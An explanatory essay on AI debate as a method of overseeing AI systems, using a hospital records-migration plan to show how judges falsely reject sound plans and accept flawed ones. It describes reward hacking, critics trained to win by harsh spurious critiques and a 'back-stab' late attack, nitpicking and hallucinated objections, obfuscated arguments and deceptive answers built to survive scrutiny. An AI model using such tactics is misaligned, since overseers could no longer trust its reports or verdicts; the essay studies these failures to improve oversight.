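# Criticizing and Defending Long Plans in AI Debate: How Judges Come to Reject Good Plans and Accept Bad Ones

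## How an AI debate over a plan works, and the two ways its judge can err

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about a question or a proposed plan, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems that might come to know far more than their supervisors. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give such systems accurate feedback despite their supervisors' limited skill and time.

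A long plan has many steps, so a critic can nearly always find something wrong with it, and a judge who gives weight to every complaint will reject good plans. Having many steps also makes a serious mistake easy to miss, and a judge who hears no convincing complaint may approve a plan that does harm. Most experiments so far have used mathematics problems, code or short factual claims, so applying their results to plans takes some inference.

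### Why judge a dispute instead of an answer

Irving and colleagues started by considering increasingly difficult tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one, which is enough to train a system. For harder tasks, people cannot recognise good performance either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. One remedy is to train a system to point out flaws. But an alleged flaw may also be hard to assess, and may rest on a mistake that somebody has to point out in turn. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches a statement the judge can assess unaided.

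In the board game Go, for example, a novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good. But if another copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. The game follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible games, but because both players are strong, the result is evidence about the original move. Irving and colleagues hoped that arguments would work the same way, and supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power can settle much harder questions by debate than alone.

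The proposal rests on a claim about debates with real judges, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and ran a small test of it. Two programs had access to a handwritten digit, and each committed to a claim about which digit it was, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that received no other information. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But lying was harder in this test than it would be in a debate over a plan, because neither program could fake a pixel, whereas a debater can claim anything about what a step of a plan will do.

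Their thought experiment about a mathematical proof is closer to the case of a long plan. The proof runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They continue until the disagreement has narrowed to a single inference, simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what many of the terms mean. The attacker cannot keep switching to new complaints, because it named the location of the first error at the outset. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the opponent never mentions. The example also assumes that the attacker knows where the mistake is.

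### Two rival answers, or one proposal under attack

The 2018 design is symmetric: both debaters see a question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2018 paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Each debater chooses what to argue for, and the two may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

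Experimenters often drop that freedom and assign the truth to one side, so that they can easily measure whether the truth wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers induced a mistaken belief about the general topic in about half of the judges before the debate. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. With no induced prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The debaters were not trained for this task,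 and arguing over one factual claim in a few hundred words is very different from debating a forty-step plan.

A symmetric debate over plans would compare two plans. The judge would decide which one is better, but not whether either is good enough for the hospital or company to carry out.

In propose-critique-decide, the other main format, the judge answers that question directly. A *proposer* puts forward one plan or answer, a *critic* examines it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this format at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution; Bob, the critic, writes a critique; and a smaller model, the judge, decides whether Alice's final answer is right. In a longer variant, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides.

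The critic's job varies between experiments. Kenton and colleagues told Bob in one version to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and in another to present the strongest evidence against whatever Alice had written. In both versions, Bob's reward depended on Alice losing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a checker than an opponent.

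In either format, the material under debate may be too long for a judge to take in. For a robot or other system that acts step by step, Irving and colleagues suggested a separate debate for every action. A plan written out in advance is more like what they called an answer that is too big, such as a 100-page report. In that case, the debaters fix their whole answers at the start and then show the judge only the parts that matter to the dispute.

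### The verdict as a training signal

Irving and colleagues meant debate chiefly as a way to train models, rather than as a procedure for making decisions. In training, two sides argue over a proposed plan and a judge rules. The verdict determines the reward, so the model shifts towards whatever wins. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate. The hope is that a model that has repeatedly lost by making bad proposals will stop making them.

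In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge votes eight times on each solution. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. One model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles, while the judge stays fixed. For comparison, they also trained a model with plain reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the RLAIF of their title), using only the judge's opinion of each solution and no critic. That model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues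 put more weight on how long the improvement lasted than on the modest gain at the peak. They measured accuracy against known correct answers, which nobody has for a new plan.

The theory of debate has mostly studied the game and neglected how models are trained to play it, a gap that Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Proofs in this literature typically show that the debater with the true answer has a winning strategy against any opponent, given a judge whose standards both sides know. They don't show that a model in training will find that strategy. The paper's example of something people cannot work out for themselves is which action to take when the choice involves long-term planning.

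### A plan and the case for it

Suppose a hospital has to move its prescription records to a new database, and an AI system proposes a 40-step plan that includes backing up the old records, converting them, running tests and switching the wards over. The plan has small weaknesses. Night staff are trained only two days before the switch, and the schedule allows two hours for a changeover that might take three. The wards would work from printed lists during the changeover.

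Suppose the plan has two versions that differ only at step 23, which converts the dosages. The old database has a single column for the dose. Most wards entered the amount given each time, but one ward entered the daily total and flagged those records. In the sound version, step 23 reads the flag and divides the total by the number of daily doses. In the flawed version, it copies the figure and drops the flag. The new database then lists a patient who should receive 100 mg three times a day as due 300 mg three times a day. No error message appears, and the figure matches the one in the old database.

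The plan is the list of 40 actions. The *case for the plan* is the argument that carrying them out will move the records without unacceptable harm. It may have far more steps than the plan, since each action needs some reason to think it will work and won't interfere with the others. Safety engineers similarly distinguish a system from its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting, and a well-designed system can have a badly argued safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI system trained through debate to do research.

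The same can happen to the sound version of the hospital's plan. Asked why no dosage will change, the proposer might answer that both databases record doses the same way. A competent critic can prove this false by pointing to the flag. The plan still works, because step 23 handles the difference the proposer overlooked.

To defend the flawed version, the proposer might report a trial run in which all 200,000 records arrived and every dose figure matched the original. The report is true and the test sounds like the right one, but it doesn't check the flag. The proposer could say this without having noticed the problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a more sinister possibility, in which an AI system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

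Whether a bad defence gets a good plan rejected depends on what the judge has to rule on. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to win by refuting just *one* of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, because this keeps debates short. Under that rule, the judge could reject the sound plan because of the false remark about the two databases. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not on her reasoning, so a right answer with a clumsy derivation should win. That rule is hard to apply to plans, because a plan has no final answer to compare with a reference and its consequences lie in the future. A judge who ignores the defender's arguments therefore has very little left to judge by.

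### False rejection and false acceptance

A *fatal flaw* is a defect that by itself makes a plan fail or do unacceptable harm. The flaw in step 23 is fatal, but the late training for night staff is not. A plan is *sound* if it has no fatal flaw. Since a plan can be sound or unsound, and the judge can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The judge accepts | The judge rejects |
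|---|---|---|
| **The plan is sound** | Correct: the records move safely | **False rejection:** the hospital loses a good plan over a weakness it could have lived with |
| **The plan has a fatal flaw** | **False acceptance:** some patients are due three times their dose | Correct: the old records stay in use until somebody repairs step 23 |

Many papers use statistical terms instead. *False positives* are wrong solutions that a judge accepts, and *false negatives* are correct solutions that it rejects. For example, *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that the models sometimes marked down correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because of uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation.

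A single accuracy figure can hide either kind of error. If 90 out of 100 plans are good, a judge who accepts all 100 is 90% accurate but has rejected none of the 10 bad ones. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues score their judge with a correlation coefficient that uses all four cells of the table. The table is still a simplification, because plans, unlike answers to math problems, can be good or bad to different degrees.

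The two errors also affect training differently. Elasky and colleagues write that false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. On this view false acceptance is worse, which seems right for the proposer. But when the critic is also being trained, as in Kenton and colleagues' set-up, every vote against a sound proposal rewards the critic for an objection that should have failed.

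Errors of either kind can do disproportionate damage in training. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which the best debaters, facing a faultless judge, make at most *d* wrong proposals before learning the task. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of wrong proposals grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. Errors do much less damage to a model that learns from ordinary labelled examples, whose error rate can approach the rate of bad labels over time. Lechner and colleagues chose these problems to prove a worst case, so they don't show how much judge errors would harm a typical debate.

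One effect of a long plan is to push the judge towards false rejection. Forty steps give a critic a lot to object to, and a critic whose reward depends on rejection has reason to raise every objection it can. Some objections will be true but minor, like the one about the changeover that might run an hour late. Others will be *spurious criticism*, meaning they are false, or true but presented as far more serious than they are. The judge knows less than the critic and may be unable to tell these from a fatal flaw.

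The judge can also make the opposite error, false acceptance, when a plan has a flaw that nobody can point to. For example, the critic may never learn what the flag in the old database meant. In a harder case, the case for the plan is an *obfuscated argument*, which Buhl and colleagues define as one containing a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. The critic may then suspect that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge which step is wrong.

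## When an objection is a reason to reject a plan

Some objections to the hospital's plan are reason to reject it immediately and others deserve no attention, depending on whether the objection is true and what would happen if nobody acted on it.

A *false* objection describes a weakness the plan doesn't have. For example, the critic might say that step 23 of the sound version drops the flag on daily totals, when that step reads the flag. A *trivial* objection is true but makes no important difference. An example is the complaint that night staff train two days before the switch when a week would be more comfortable. A *repairable* objection identifies a real problem that the proposer can fix while keeping the plan. If the printed lists cover two hours of doses and the changeover takes three, nurses will spend an hour without lists, so the hospital should print longer ones. A *fatal* objection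 identifies a fatal flaw, such as the conversion in the flawed version that triples some patients' doses.

These categories overlap a little, because a fatal flaw may also be easy to repair. The judge also can't sort objections by their wording, because the same objection, "Step 23 drops the flag", is false about one version of the plan and fatal to the other.

### The argument that nitpicking wins

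There is a simple argument that critics will defeat good plans without ever telling a lie:

1. A long plan almost always has some true weakness.
2. The critic chooses which weakness to show.
3. The judge loses confidence whenever it hears a true objection.
4. So the judge rejects good plans.

A simple calculation supports the claim that long plans almost always have a weakness. Suppose each step in a good 40-step plan has an independent 5% chance of a minor weakness. The chance that no step has one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of such plans have at least one weakness. The figure is about 40% for ten-step plans and 10% for two-step plans.

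Independence is a strong assumption. If a quarter of the plans came from a careless planner who made mistakes on 20% of steps, and the rest were perfect, the average would still be 5% per step, but only a quarter of the plans would have anything wrong with them. On the other hand, the calculation only counts weaknesses in the actions. A critic can also attack the argument for the plan, which usually has many more steps than the plan itself.

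The critic has to choose which objections to raise, since nobody can discuss 40 steps in one short turn. Kenton and colleagues, for example, told their honest critic to stop after the "single, outcome-changing error". A critic that chose this way would save the judge a lot of work. But a critic whose only goal is a rejection will choose the objection most likely to persuade the judge, which may not be the most serious one.

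### How far one objection should move the judge

The argument's weak point is the step from losing confidence in the plan to rejecting it. A true objection should usually lower a judge's confidence, but the drop may be tiny.

Suppose 70% of the plans that reach the judge are good. The critic finds a true objection to 87% of the good plans and 98% of the bad ones. (Bad plans would reach 98% if about 9% of their steps had a minor weakness.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a plan is good once the critic has objected to it:

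P(good | objection) = (0.70 × 0.87) / (0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 0.609 / 0.903 ≈ 0.67

So the judge should go from 70% confident to 67% confident. Nearly every plan draws an objection, so hearing one is barely news.

Now take a judge who believes that only 10% of good plans draw objections, but is right about everything else:

P(good | objection) = (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 0.07 / 0.364 ≈ 0.19

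After the same true objection to the same plan, this judge's confidence in it drops from 70% to 19%. The judge's belief is understandable. Ten percent is about right for a two-step plan, so a judge could learn that figure from short proposals and then apply it to long ones. A judge could also learn it from colleagues, who often speak up only when something bothers them, but a critic whose reward depends on rejection will object regardless.

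This mistake leads the judge to reject most good plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 700 are good, and the critic has a true objection to 609 of the good ones. If the mistaken judge rejects every plan that draws an objection, it rejects those 609 along with 294 bad ones, and gets 385 of the 1,000 verdicts right. A judge that ignored the critic and accepted every plan would get 700 right. The well-informed judge isn't fooled by the objections, but if it accepts any plan that is more likely good than bad, it also accepts every plan and gets 700 right, so the debate doesn't improve its verdicts.

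The judge's threshold matters too. If accepting a bad plan is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the judge should accept only when it is at least 90% confident that the plan is good. It should therefore reject a plan at 70% confidence, before hearing the critic, and still reject it at 67%, after an objection. It would accept only the rare plan that draws no objection, because the lack of an objection raises its confidence to about 94%. So a well-informed judge can reject most good plans when the stakes are high. This happens because the judge started with too little evidence that the plans were good, not because of nitpicking.

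A hospital could correct the judge's mistaken belief by running the critic on old plans known to have worked and counting how often it objects. This would require a collection of such plans that resemble the new ones.

### What makes an objection informative

The rarer an objection is among good plans than among bad ones, the more it should move the judge. In the example above, the rates are nearly equal, at 0.87 for good plans and 0.98 for bad ones. The judge would need eight independent pieces of evidence this weak before concluding that the plan was more likely bad than good.

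The objection that step 23 drops the flag is much stronger evidence against a plan than a minor complaint is, though critics make such objections far less often. If critics make a convincing objection of this kind against 20% of bad plans and, by mistake, against 1% of good ones, then hearing one should lower the judge's confidence that the plan is good from 70% to about 10%.

The more serious a flaw is, the rarer it is in good plans. A sound plan by definition has no fatal flaws, so a judge who was certain that a fatal objection was true would have to reject the plan at once. In practice, the judge may doubt whether the objection is true or whether it is as serious as the critic claims. Minor weaknesses occur in both good and bad plans, so proving that they are real does little to help the judge tell good plans from bad ones.

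So it helps if the judge can check a serious objection. Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming contest, where the task was to construct a tree and the proposer's program passed only four of ten hidden tests. The judge accepted the program when there was no critic. When a critic argued from a lower bound, a value that no valid answer can go below, the judge worked out the bound again for itself, devised a new test that neither debater had run, and changed its verdict. For the hospital plan, the critic could name one flagged record and ask the judge to follow it through step 23. The judge couldn't check an objection about the night staff in the same way, because the switch hasn't happened yet.

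An objection's severity also depends on how much the conclusion relies on the point it attacks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If 50 out of 99 papers do, discrediting one of them overturns the claim. If 66 do, a critic would have to discredit 17. Other claims are false if any one of their parts is false.

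The hospital's plan contains both sorts. The expectation that nurses will cope with the new screens might rest on a survey, a trial on two wards and the experience of other hospitals, and it could still be justified without any one of these. The claim that no patient's dose will change holds only if every conversion step works. A judge who only counts errors will miss that an error in a conversion step is much more serious than one of the same size in the evidence about nurses.

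### When opposing advocates correct a naive judge

Perhaps the judge doesn't need to be so careful, since the proposer can present evidence too. Economists study this possibility through *persuasion games*. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews a version in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. The sellers can leave things out, as long as what they do say is true.

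In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision-maker may not need this competition, and that it is generally not enough for one who is unsophisticated or badly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

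That is encouraging for AI debate, where the critic usually gains when the proposer loses. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found a similarly hopeful result for civil trials. Their jury starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each litigant chose what to show. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

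Cao and Sun (2026) use a small example in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* to show that the result depends on how the rules divide the judge's attention. One fifth of all observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the judge's estimate to be high and shows only 9s, while the other wants it to be low and shows only 4s. The judge averages whatever it sees. If both advocates show the same number of observations, the judge's estimate is 6.5, even though every observation is genuine.

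Cao and Sun fix this by giving each advocate an equal number of slots, each tied to a particular observation and left empty if the advocate withholds that observation. The advocate for a high estimate then fills only a fifth of its slots, while the advocate for a low estimate fills four fifths. With many observations, the average is 5. If the advocates can use their empty slots for other observations that favor their side, the answer goes back to 6.5.

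A debate with equal word limits looks more like the version that goes wrong. A critic who has found only two small weaknesses in a 40-step plan can spend its whole word limit on them, so the judge hears as much about those two as about everything that works. Giving the critic a separate space for each step, with 38 left visibly blank, would show the judge how rare the weaknesses were. But it would also leave very little room to explain a complicated fatal flaw, a problem that doesn't arise when the evidence is just a list of numbers.

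Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found a related problem in a mathematical model of AI debate. The judge in their model updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to present. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, their weights add up, and each debater starts with its strongest. The judge's final error then equals the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side has left unsaid. Suppose each side gets two turns. The critic of the hospital plan presents both of the plan's weaknesses, while the proposer still has reasons to trust 38 other steps and no time to give them, so the judge underrates the plan. The error would disappear if both sides had enough turns to finish, but the judge doesn't have time for that when the plan is long.

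*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. Cao and Sun cite it as support for the view that people are not sceptical enough about selection, but note that it doesn't show people ignoring selection altogether. A human judge may therefore fall somewhere between the judge who drops to 67% and the one who drops to 19%.

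Most of these models also assume that the decision-maker can verify what it is shown, which makes them harder to apply to plans. A judge may be able to verify that the changeover could take three hours, but the two sides will dispute whether that means an inconvenient evening or missed doses. *Adversarial Decision Making* models a court that chooses between the two sides' interpretations of the evidence and can't perfectly tell which is more likely to be right. Each side then has a reason to stretch its interpretation, because a more extreme one is less likely to win but gains the side more if it does, and the court's decisions are biased as a result. A critic whose reward depends only on the verdict gets no larger reward for a more extreme interpretation, but it still has to present problems serious enough to justify rejection. If the plan has only minor weaknesses, the critic has to exaggerate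 them.

Giving one side more power to probe the other doesn't always help. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant. In the model, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards.

### The question put to the judge

So far the judge has been deciding whether the plan is "good". The hospital could take that to mean that the plan has no flaws, that it will work, or that it is better than doing nothing. An objection can settle whether the plan is good in one of these senses and be irrelevant to another.

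If the question is whether a plan is free of flaws, the critic nearly always wins, and rightly so, because only 13% of good 40-step plans have no weakness. Even a flawless plan is hard to defend against this question, because the proposer has to show that every step is sound, while the critic only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. Suppose the proposer has time to prove that ten of the 40 steps are flawless, and the judge gives each of the other 30 a 95% chance of being flawless. The judge should then put the chance that the whole plan is flawless at only 21%.

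If the judge asks whether the plan will work, trivial objections are no longer reasons to reject it, since a plan can work despite many weaknesses. This is the closest equivalent to Kenton and colleagues' question of whether the final answer is right. But answering it requires a prediction, and the grounds for a prediction are often hard to set out as a chain of steps. Buhl and colleagues point out that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that research plans in particular may be hard to defend deductively. An experienced administrator, for example, might be right that a changeover will go smoothly but be unable to prove it. A judge who treats the lack of proof as a flaw in the plan is again asking for perfection.

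Comparing the plan with doing nothing changes the dispute again, because the existing system has flaws too. Imagine that staff at the hospital copy doses by hand from the old database, and five in every 10,000 come out wrong. A plan that reduces this to one in 10,000 is clearly better than doing nothing, though whether it "works" depends on how much harm is acceptable. A plan might also work perfectly and still be a waste of money if the old database would have lasted another ten years.

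In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized colleagues who judged real institutions against an ideal. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* names Kenneth Arrow as the target. Demsetz called their method the "nirvana approach" and said that people who use it look for gaps between the real and the ideal, then conclude from any gap that the real arrangement is inefficient (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He preferred to compare the available arrangements with each other. An ideal can still serve as a standard if every option is measured against it.

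Demsetz also lists three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, and they apply well to debates about plans. A critic could commit the "grass greener" fallacy by listing the risks of moving the records while assuming that the old database has none. A critic who demanded two more weeks of training but ignored the drawbacks of two more weeks on the old system would be committing the "free lunch" fallacy. And a critic who objects that the plan relies on tired nurses reading a list correctly may be committing the "people could be different" fallacy, if every alternative relies on the same nurses.

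People easily slip into this way of thinking. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of it, in an article on property rights published two years before his attack on Arrow. Cole says Demsetz claimed to compare institutions in that article but analysed only one. A judge who hears a proposer and a critic argue about a single plan can easily make the same mistake, because nobody has described the alternative in comparable detail.

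The comparative question can set a very low standard, because even a careless plan beats a bad enough old system. The critic should then be free to propose a better alternative, such as the same plan a month later with one more test. The critic would have to defend that alternative against objections too, and the debate would start to resemble Irving and colleagues' original contest between rival answers.

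### Flaws that the proposer can fix

Very often the better alternative is the same plan with one step changed. A judge who can only accept or reject the plan must either leave the printed lists too short or discard 39 steps that nobody disputes.

Pointing to an answer that was already in the plan is different from amending the plan. When the critic says that one ward recorded daily totals, the proposer of the sound version can reply that step 23 already allows for this. The plan hasn't changed, so the objection has failed. Kovařík and Carey describe this pattern as an unlikely problem paired with an equally unlikely fix. In their model, the judge's estimate drops to zero when the critic reveals the problem and recovers when the proposer reveals the fix. The proposer loses only a turn, but a critic with enough such problems can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

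An amendment is different, because the proposer is admitting that the original plan could have been better. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues' game, a debater who amends an answer should lose. In their holiday example, if Alice proposes Alaska and switches to Hawaii after her opponent suggests Bali, she should lose even if Hawaii is the best choice. The rule makes sense in training, where the aim is for Alice to propose Hawaii at the start. But a hospital that needs a plan by Friday shouldn't reject the best one because it was proposed late.

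Counting votes doesn't solve the problem either. A reward of 0.75 in Kenton and colleagues' experiment reflects a split among the judge's votes. It doesn't mean the solution was three quarters right or needed one small correction. A judge that was sure that the printed lists were too short and that the rest was fine would still have to vote one way or the other.

A judge could also have a third verdict, "accept if amended", which sends the plan back for repair. This might never end, because the critic will find something wrong with each new version too. If the critic raises only real weaknesses, the number of rounds depends on how many new ones each repair creates. A good 40-step plan has two minor weaknesses on average. If the critic shows one per round, and each repair has a 50% chance of creating another, the plan will need about four rounds on average. If each repair creates one or more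 new weaknesses on average, the rounds may never end. The critic can also keep making false objections indefinitely, so the judge still has to be able to recognise them.

A third verdict would also change what the proposer learns in training. A model that can always amend its plan has less reason to check it beforehand, since the critic will do so. Rejecting the flawed plan outright would teach the model to check step 23 before submitting the plan. Repair is therefore more useful to a hospital deciding what to do with a particular plan than to a laboratory training a model to write good plans unaided. A laboratory could still allow amendments if it based the proposer's reward on its first draft and sent only the repaired version to the wards.

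## What critics learn when they are rewarded for rejection

The first model-written critiques came from systems that researchers at OpenAI built to help people notice mistakes. These systems raised many weak objections even though nobody rewarded them for a rejection.

### Critics built to help people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate people's critiques of short summaries. Paid reviewers looked for flaws in new summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Reviewers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without them, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though they also found more serious ones.

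Those lower ratings could mean that the reviewers had become more observant or just fussier. To find out which, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary. Reviewers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and reviewers without help 27%. The writers also judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra objections were about as good as the rest. But the reviewers could discard any suggestion they thought was wrong, while the model had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect.

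Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs, then ranked several critiques of each program. They were told to favour critiques that were accurate, thorough and free of nitpicks. CriticGPT then learned by reinforcement to write critiques the contractors would rank highly. It caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

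CriticGPT also raised far more false alarms than people did. Some were nitpicks, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) defines as small, unhelpful complaints, and others were hallucinated bugs, problems that weren't there. Human reviewers had the lowest rate of both, followed by humans working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and the ordinary ChatGPT model. So training against nitpicks helped, but McAleese and colleagues still called the remaining rate "quite high". In one of their samples, CriticGPT found a real security hole in a short program that opens a file, but its critique also listed opening the file only for reading as a possible source of vulnerabilities, and concluded that all these issues needed fixing.

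False alarms are hard to remove because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to find a real bug. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They built an adjustable search that generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest score, which combined its predicted ranking with a bonus for each passage it criticized. A bigger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

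The same trade-off applies to a plan with one fatal flaw. Suppose each comment a critic makes has an independent 10% chance of identifying that flaw and a 20% chance of being spurious. With four comments, the critic has a 34% chance of finding the flaw and a 59% chance of raising at least one spurious objection. With twelve comments, these chances rise to 72% and 93%. The longer critique is more useful if the judge can check each comment, but worse otherwise.

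People can't always tell real problems from hallucinated ones either. OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about hallucinated problems. But critics can also expose mistakes that people have missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it claimed to find a problem, a reviewer who read the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

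Researchers then trained critics inside debates, where another model can answer them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about long texts by having them debate copies of themselves. AI judges answered questions about the texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained this way. The researchers found no such benefit from training for *consultancy*, in which a single model tries to persuade the judge without an opponent.

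### Training the critic to win

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic together on competition mathematics problems and tracked both the proposals and the judge's verdicts. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. In one set of runs the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and in another it was also Qwen3-30B. The judge's weights never changed.

The propose-critique-decide format was used in two lengths. The two-turn version ends with the critic's attack, and the four-turn version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. In both, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution.

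The researchers compared the debates with two kinds of training that used no critic. They expected consultancy, in which a judge evaluates a solution without hearing from a critic, to do worst, because a weak judge often can't tell whether a solution is right. They expected reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on the known correct answers, to do best.

With the Llama judge, the results followed that order. Proposers in all four runs became more accurate on problems held back from training, and both debate versions finished between consultancy and verifiable rewards. With the Qwen judge, the four runs had similar results. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training began, so a critic had little to add. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate over code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better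 than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong.

The judges' verdicts, however, became less accurate during training. Wells and colleagues measured *judge alignment* by scoring each verdict 1 if the judge accepted a correct solution or rejected an incorrect one, and 0 otherwise. They also tracked the rate of false rejection, written P(reject | correct). In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge alignment dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because false rejections rose. With the Qwen judge, the same decline was slower and less severe.

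A judge can catch a larger share of bad solutions while its verdicts become less accurate overall. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of solutions are correct early in training, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are then right 88% of the time. Later, 85% of solutions are correct, and the judge rejects 60% of the correct ones and 95% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are now right only 48% of the time. The proposer's improvement lowers the judge's accuracy here, because a judge that rejects most correct solutions makes more mistakes as more solutions become correct.

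### Harsh criticism and the late attack

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts to see why the judge was rejecting correct solutions. They found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in extremely harsh terms, repeatedly declaring solutions inadequate, incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". They called this the spurious-critique strategy. The weaker judge seemed unable to resist the emotive language.

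Complaining that an argument lacks proof is an effective tactic, whether or not the critic intends it as one. A judge who accepts the complaint is now asking whether the argument is complete instead of whether the answer is right. The hospital's critic could use this tactic by saying that the plan "fails to meet the standard of a fully validated migration", which may well be true of every plan the hospital has ever carried out.

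In the four-turn debates, the critic learned another trick, which Wells and colleagues called the back-stab strategy. The critic first agreed with the proposer that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its last turn. The proposer had already used its only rebuttal to answer a critique that contained no attack, so even in this longer debate it could not respond to the attack when it came.

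Wells and colleagues blamed two flaws in the protocol. The critic always gains from persuading the judge that a solution is wrong and gains nothing from being honest. It also speaks last in both the two-turn and four-turn versions. They expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

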